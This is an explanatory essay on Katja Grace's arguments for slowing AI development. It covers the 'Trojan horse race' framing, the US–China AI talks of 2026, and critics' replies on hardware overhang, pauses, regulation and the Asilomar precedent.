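Nearly three years after the op-ed, Grace (2026) tried to explain the point again in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She conceded that it was hard to get across, because the companies plainly are racing and say so. In response, she distinguished what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. If a group of champions are playing chess as hard as they can, but all the prizes in the room are for checkers, they aren't in a chess tournament and their strategy is a mistake.

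She gives two reasons why the distinction matters. People justify imposing huge risks on others by saying they need to win. They also give up on coordinating because they assume their rivals face the same incentives and will never stop. Both arguments hold only if the incentives reward racing, and the fact that people are racing doesn't show this.

She compares competing to build AI to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city has little reason to want the biggest horse just because other cities are pulling theirs in.

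Two readers of *AI as a Trojan horse race* on the forum LessWrong objected that a real Trojan horse destroys only the city that lets it in. An AI system with bad goals would destroy the other cities too, so leaving its own horse outside doesn't make a city safer. One reader suggested that the competitors are pulling horses into different districts of the same city. The other concluded that the only rational strategies are to play as hard as possible or to find a way to stop the whole game.

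The critics are right about the horse image, and thin ice was a better one because everybody falls in together. But their objection doesn't show that racing is wise. If every extra horse may contain more soldiers, a city can still make things worse by pulling in its own. Grace had recommended stopping the whole game in TIME.

A reader of *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on Grace's blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, thought people were confusing an arms race with a contest to cross a line first. The reader thought AI was closer to an arms race, unless AI systems turn out to improve themselves much faster than many advocates of racing expect.

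By then some people at AI companies were saying similar things. Deseret News (2026) quoted Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who feared that in an international race to the bottom "no nation will win, and we will all lose together." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead whatever the consequences absurd given the stakes. It also reported that AI executives increasingly thought they couldn't safely slow the race on their own, and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. That is roughly the position of a player in the middle range of Grace's game, who would stop if the others did.

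### What the United States and China have agreed

Grace complained in 2023 that people had scarcely explored ways to coordinate. The US and Chinese governments took a first step in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, when they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, matches the American account on both points. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

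US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun by 11 November (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen reports that neither side has explained how this will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

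These talks are evidence against the claim that nobody can discuss AI risk with China, but much weaker evidence that the two countries could slow down together. Grace wanted commitments that each side could verify, and the governments have announced no way of checking the military promise. Nothing they have announced limits how fast anyone builds more powerful systems, either.

Bessent was explicit that the competition would continue. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. These restrictions slow China but leave American companies free to continue, which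 is nearly the opposite of the signal Grace had proposed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

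## How did she think AI could be slowed, and what did critics answer?

Someone could agree with Grace about racing and still doubt that AI can be slowed, or that slowing it would help. When Grace wrote about slowing AI in December 2022, she meant any of three things. Overall progress might slow, for instance because funding fell. People and money might move from the riskiest work to safer work. Or researchers might halt some kinds of work until they were confident it was safe, which for some systems could mean forever.

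She suspected that "slowing down AI" made people picture terrorism or an impossibly perfect global agreement, so she listed more ordinary methods. Researchers can decline to work on making AI more powerful and persuade their colleagues to do the same. Labs can agree in advance on precautions for particular situations. Governments can limit the supply of chips. A journal could check a result and announce it without publishing the details, while keeping a record of who found it first.

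She took the journal idea from Leo Szilard, a physicist who tried to keep nuclear research from helping Nazi Germany. According to Samuel, Szilard persuaded some colleagues to keep their discoveries quiet, but then came to fear a German bomb and joined Albert Einstein in urging President Roosevelt to start an American nuclear program. He is an awkward model because he ended up promoting the race he had tried to prevent.

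Grace also thought people could coordinate without a treaty. Her example was that almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it's a bad idea. If AI is bad even for the people who build it, spreading good information might do much to slow its development. Where information isn't enough, stigma or similar laws in different countries might work.

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, agreed with many of her points but complained that "slowing" covered too many things. He wrote that limiting computing power, moving people into safety work and raising the alarm are very different activities, and that many were already happening. He wanted to keep the word for reducing the rate at which AI abilities improve, whatever companies release. He doubted that holding back releases would slow that rate, because much of the progress came from cheaper computing, and labs such as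 DeepMind didn't depend on quick revenue from their newest models. His distinction is useful because a company can delay a product while its researchers continue at full speed.

### What a delay would buy

Grace's basic argument was that if something might kill you, it is good to have more time. On Hear This Idea she said this would be true even if nobody had a plan, and that people were in fact working on alignment. Slower progress would also make it less likely that one company or AI system suddenly gained a great deal of control. If new systems arrived gradually, people would be more likely to notice that something was wrong.

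In the essay she added that each year of delay gives humanity eight billion person-years, of which people need to use only a tiny part well. Countries that can't cooperate now might be able to later. Public opinion can also change fast, as it did in February 2020 as the pandemic spread, so a campaign that wins one year of delay may win more.

Yudkowsky had argued that if the leading labs held back, somebody else would destroy the world a year or two later. Grace replied that regulation and public distaste often delay things much longer than that. She also thought he was assuming a world full of groups that either want to destroy it or are badly mistaken about the danger.

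Grace was tentative about all this, but firmer about what she saw as a double standard. People in AI safety had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superhuman machine, yet they thought getting many people to agree on something was hopelessly ambitious.

Grace discussed some of the drawbacks of delay. One was that people alive today might die before advanced AI could extend their lives. She thought narrower systems might deliver much of the medical progress, though she acknowledged that others disagreed. She said less about the fear that a halt would never end, which sounded so wild to her that she thought she must be missing part of the reasoning.

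Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, gave some of that reasoning in a 2023 essay against the pause letter and similar proposals. A worldwide ban would need a government strong enough to enforce it everywhere, and Belrose feared that such a government could become a permanent tyranny. Grace's looser kind of coordination, in which countries adopt similar rules for their own reasons, largely avoids this danger but leaves nobody to stop a country that refuses.

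### Technologies that people have held back

Many people told Grace that nobody can stop a valuable technology. She answered by listing technologies that people have slowed out of caution or for ethical reasons. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement, and when someone in China edited babies' genes, the authorities imprisoned him.

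A valuable technology can go undeveloped for years even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but according to Grace, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 1930, bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

These examples refute the claim that every valuable technology arrives as fast as it can. They don't show how likely people are to succeed in slowing AI, because Grace chose cases of restraint and didn't count failed attempts. Many of her best examples come from medicine and biology. Samuel pointed out that biomedicine has review boards and a tradition of doing no harm, while the technology industry has had the slogan "move fast and break things."

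On Hear This Idea, Luca asked whether people had ever slowed a technology that was actually dangerous, rather than one they were too cautious about. Grace cited the Asilomar conference, a 1970s meeting about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms.

In Grace's telling, some researchers were putting cancer-causing genes into E. coli, a human gut bacterium that was convenient because biologists used it for everything. Then somebody realized that E. coli spreads between people, so a strain that caused cancer might be a global disaster. A group of scientists called for a moratorium on that class of research, and it held even though many of their colleagues opposed it. She recalled one opponent comparing science to going into the jungle, where a tiger may eat you but you have to go anyway.

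The scientists then met at Asilomar, in California, and sorted experiments into classes with precautions for each. The rules for some of the less dangerous work included not sucking material into tubes by mouth. Grace thought there was also a top class of experiments that nobody was allowed to do.

The 1970s pause in genetic engineering resembles the AI case in that scientists stopped because of a disaster that hadn't happened, without knowing whether it could. But they could name the experiments that worried them, whereas nobody in 2023 knew which training run would produce a dangerous system. Grace also said that it is easier to slow a technology before particular people stand to make "piles of money next year." Genetic engineering was still at that stage in the 1970s, but AI was past it when she spoke.

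Asilomar is a good precedent for a short halt followed by rules, but a poor one for holding a technology back for decades. Grace wasn't sure the experiments had been dangerous. If they weren't, the moratorium shows that scientists can stop, but it didn't prevent a catastrophe. She still thought it was useful practice, because people who have paused once know that it's possible and have some of the arrangements in place for next time.

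### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

The most technical objection concerns hardware overhang, the computing power that builds up unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump in ability afterwards. On the podcast, Grace explained it using the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet built. If progress depends mainly on how cheap computing is, not building GPT-5 would hide the underlying progress without slowing it, and the next model would be a bigger leap.

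Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had raised the same objection to her December essay. He added that training methods would also become more efficient during a pause, so the overhang would come from software as well as chips. By Belrose's figures, the computing power that a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI systems could run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years.

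By the same arithmetic, a six-month pause adds only about 15 percent, but better training methods and stockpiled chips would add more. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against the one in the letter.

Grace never gave a full answer. She conceded that slowing the visible consequences of AI without slowing the underlying process could make things worse. She also said that many new arguments of this kind had appeared since her essay and that she knew of no good written account of them. Her list of methods already included one possible answer, which was to limit the production and sale of chips. Belrose thought governments would find this much harder than pausing software, since people use the same chips in consumer electronics and many kinds of science.

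Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, worried about sudden jumps but still wanted AI to slow down. She told Samuel that, in her ideal world, developers would stop making AI more powerful for five to ten years while researchers studied the existing systems until they had little left to learn. Developers would then make slightly more powerful systems and wait again. Her plan depends on people restarting in small steps, but Belrose expected them to end any real pause hastily, after a political fight that had little to do with the state of safety research.

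### Do safety researchers need stronger models?

Grace disagreed with the argument that a pause would waste time because researchers can learn to make powerful AI safe only by working with it. She told Samuel that researchers still had plenty to study, since nobody understood what was happening inside existing models.

Belrose replied that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on. They wrote theory instead, most of which Belrose considered useless or misleading. Belrose argued that a pause would bring those conditions back, because researchers learn what works by testing ideas on new systems and correcting their mistakes.

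The comparison exaggerates the problem, because researchers in a 2023 pause could still have studied GPT-4. It becomes more persuasive the longer the pause lasts, as researchers run out of things to learn from the old models.

The two also disagreed about whether badly designed rules would help. Grace argued that a regulator needs little understanding of AI to slow it down, because poorly informed rules often slow whole industries, usually by accident. Belrose expected such rules to slow safety research too, and to push other work underground or into countries with weaker safeguards. Grace's argument holds if the only aim is less AI progress overall, but one of her main reasons for wanting delay was to give safety work more time relative to everything else, and Belrose's objection matters for that aim.

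These arguments stem from a disagreement about how hard alignment is. Belrose thought it was going well, partly because developers can inspect and adjust every number inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a human brain. Someone who thinks alignment is going well will see little benefit in waiting. Belrose also put the burden of proof on people who want a pause, since societies don't pause most new technologies. Grace put it on those who oppose one. She considered slowing a dangerous technology a safe default, and thought the case for racing depended on elaborate reasoning that would be disastrous if wrong.

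### Careful companies and early alarms

Shah also objected that attempts to slow AI would mostly hurt the companies that care about safety. A worried public might win limits on computing power that apply to the labs with safety teams, while other companies avoid the limits by insisting they only make powerful tools.

On Hear This Idea, Grace discussed a version of this worry she had heard from people around her. They thought a careful company with a big lead might feel safe enough to stop just before building something dangerous, so nobody should take away its lead now. She called this plan "pretty doomy." She didn't expect the leading company to pick the right moment, or to stop for long if it were about to have AI that could take over the world. She thought a six-month pause now would probably be longer than any the company would choose then. She added that she didn't know a lot about this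 and was "definitely naive."

Her reply is a good argument against relying on one responsible company, but it doesn't address Shah's case, in which regulators restrain the careful labs and miss the reckless ones. Whether that happens depends on how governments write the rules.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected campaigns for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever." Grace objected to calling such campaigns a betrayal. She wrote that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world, and that many in her survey shared the concern about AI's risks. If safety advocates fear that powerful people will punish them for speaking up, she argued, they should say so rather than call their silence cooperation.

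Fin, her other host, objected that if people slowed AI down early and nothing terrible happened, the public might ignore the next warning. Fin suggested that campaigners might have a fixed amount of credibility and should save it. Grace thought credibility was more like a bet, because campaigners who turned out to be right would gain more of it. She expected to win, since AI would probably keep looking scary. She added that even if AI killed nobody, people would want to know why a system had made a decision about their lives, and developers were nowhere near being able to tell them.

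### Why she signed the pause letter

Grace signed the Future of Life Institute's letter after some thought. She could see why someone might hesitate to write it, because a letter that nobody noticed would make a pause look hopeless. But the letter already existed, so she only had to decide whether she wanted it to have more support. She thought that if it failed but attracted attention, it would help the next attempt.

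The criticism she took most seriously was that a short pause might erase the leading company's lead and so make the race faster afterwards. She allowed that no pause might be better than a six-month one if those were the only choices. But she thought both were pretty bad and that people should aim for a much longer pause, which a short one would make more likely.

Luca asked whether quiet persuasion inside the labs might work better than a dramatic public demand. Grace guessed that when you want something very far from what will happen by default, it's better to ask directly for it, or for something close, because a campaigner who always stays within the range of ideas people treat as reasonable, often called the Overton window, may never move it. The reaction to the letter had made her more confident that ordinary people see the danger easily, though she admitted it was hard to tell from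 inside her bubble. But one reader of her December essay wrote that friends and family thought the subject was crazy whenever it came up.

### How the essay spread

The essay did well with its intended audience. LessWrong users vote each year on the best posts from a recent year, and *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) listed it ninth by votes among 339 nominated posts. Grace's essay on the weaknesses in the argument for AI risk was twelfth.

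One reviewer guessed that the December essay had been very influential, because many people, including the reviewer, had begun trying to slow AI at around the time it came out. ChatGPT, which had appeared three weeks before the essay, could also explain the timing. The reviewer also had misgivings, arguing that technological progress has done so much for humanity that there should be a strong presumption against stopping it, and that many of the arguments winning support, such as those about lost jobs and copyright, would count against a great many harmless technologies. Grace had not minded the public worrying for imprecise reasons. The reviewer thought that allying with people who had those worries was probably right, but hard to do without starting to share their beliefs.

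Her ideas reached a general audience before the pause letter did. HOLO's *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* (2023) quoted Samuel's Vox article on 20 March, two days before the letter came out. Samuel interviewed Grace and credited her for the vaccine and cloning examples, the idea about journals and part of the argument about racing. But Samuel's line "We could just ... not build the doom machine" appears without credit, though the first heading in Grace's essay is "Averting doom by not building the doom machine."

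### What has happened since

No six-month pause followed the letter. Grace had expected that even a failure would help the next attempt, and there have been more attempts. In August 2026 a Deseret News columnist described an open letter from 1,376 engineers and other experts at leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The columnist summarized it as a request to slow down until humans can be sure of controlling the models. In the passage the columnist quoted, the signers wrote more mildly that society "may need the option to buy time."

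Few people at the leading labs signed the first letter in 2023, so the new letter supports Grace's view that asking for caution needn't turn AI researchers against those who ask. It also suggests that the earlier alarm didn't discredit everyone who raised it. It is poor evidence that the first letter caused the second, because AI became far more capable in between. At least a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some feared the reaction at work.

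In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed slowing AI research as well as the release of new models. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. It recommends a slowdown that the United States and China can each verify, in which companies in several countries advance slowly and reveal nearly everything except their models' weights.

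This is the kind of large request that Grace preferred in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher, told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Grace had hoped for more, because she thought a large request could change what people were willing to consider. Neither government has adopted the plan.
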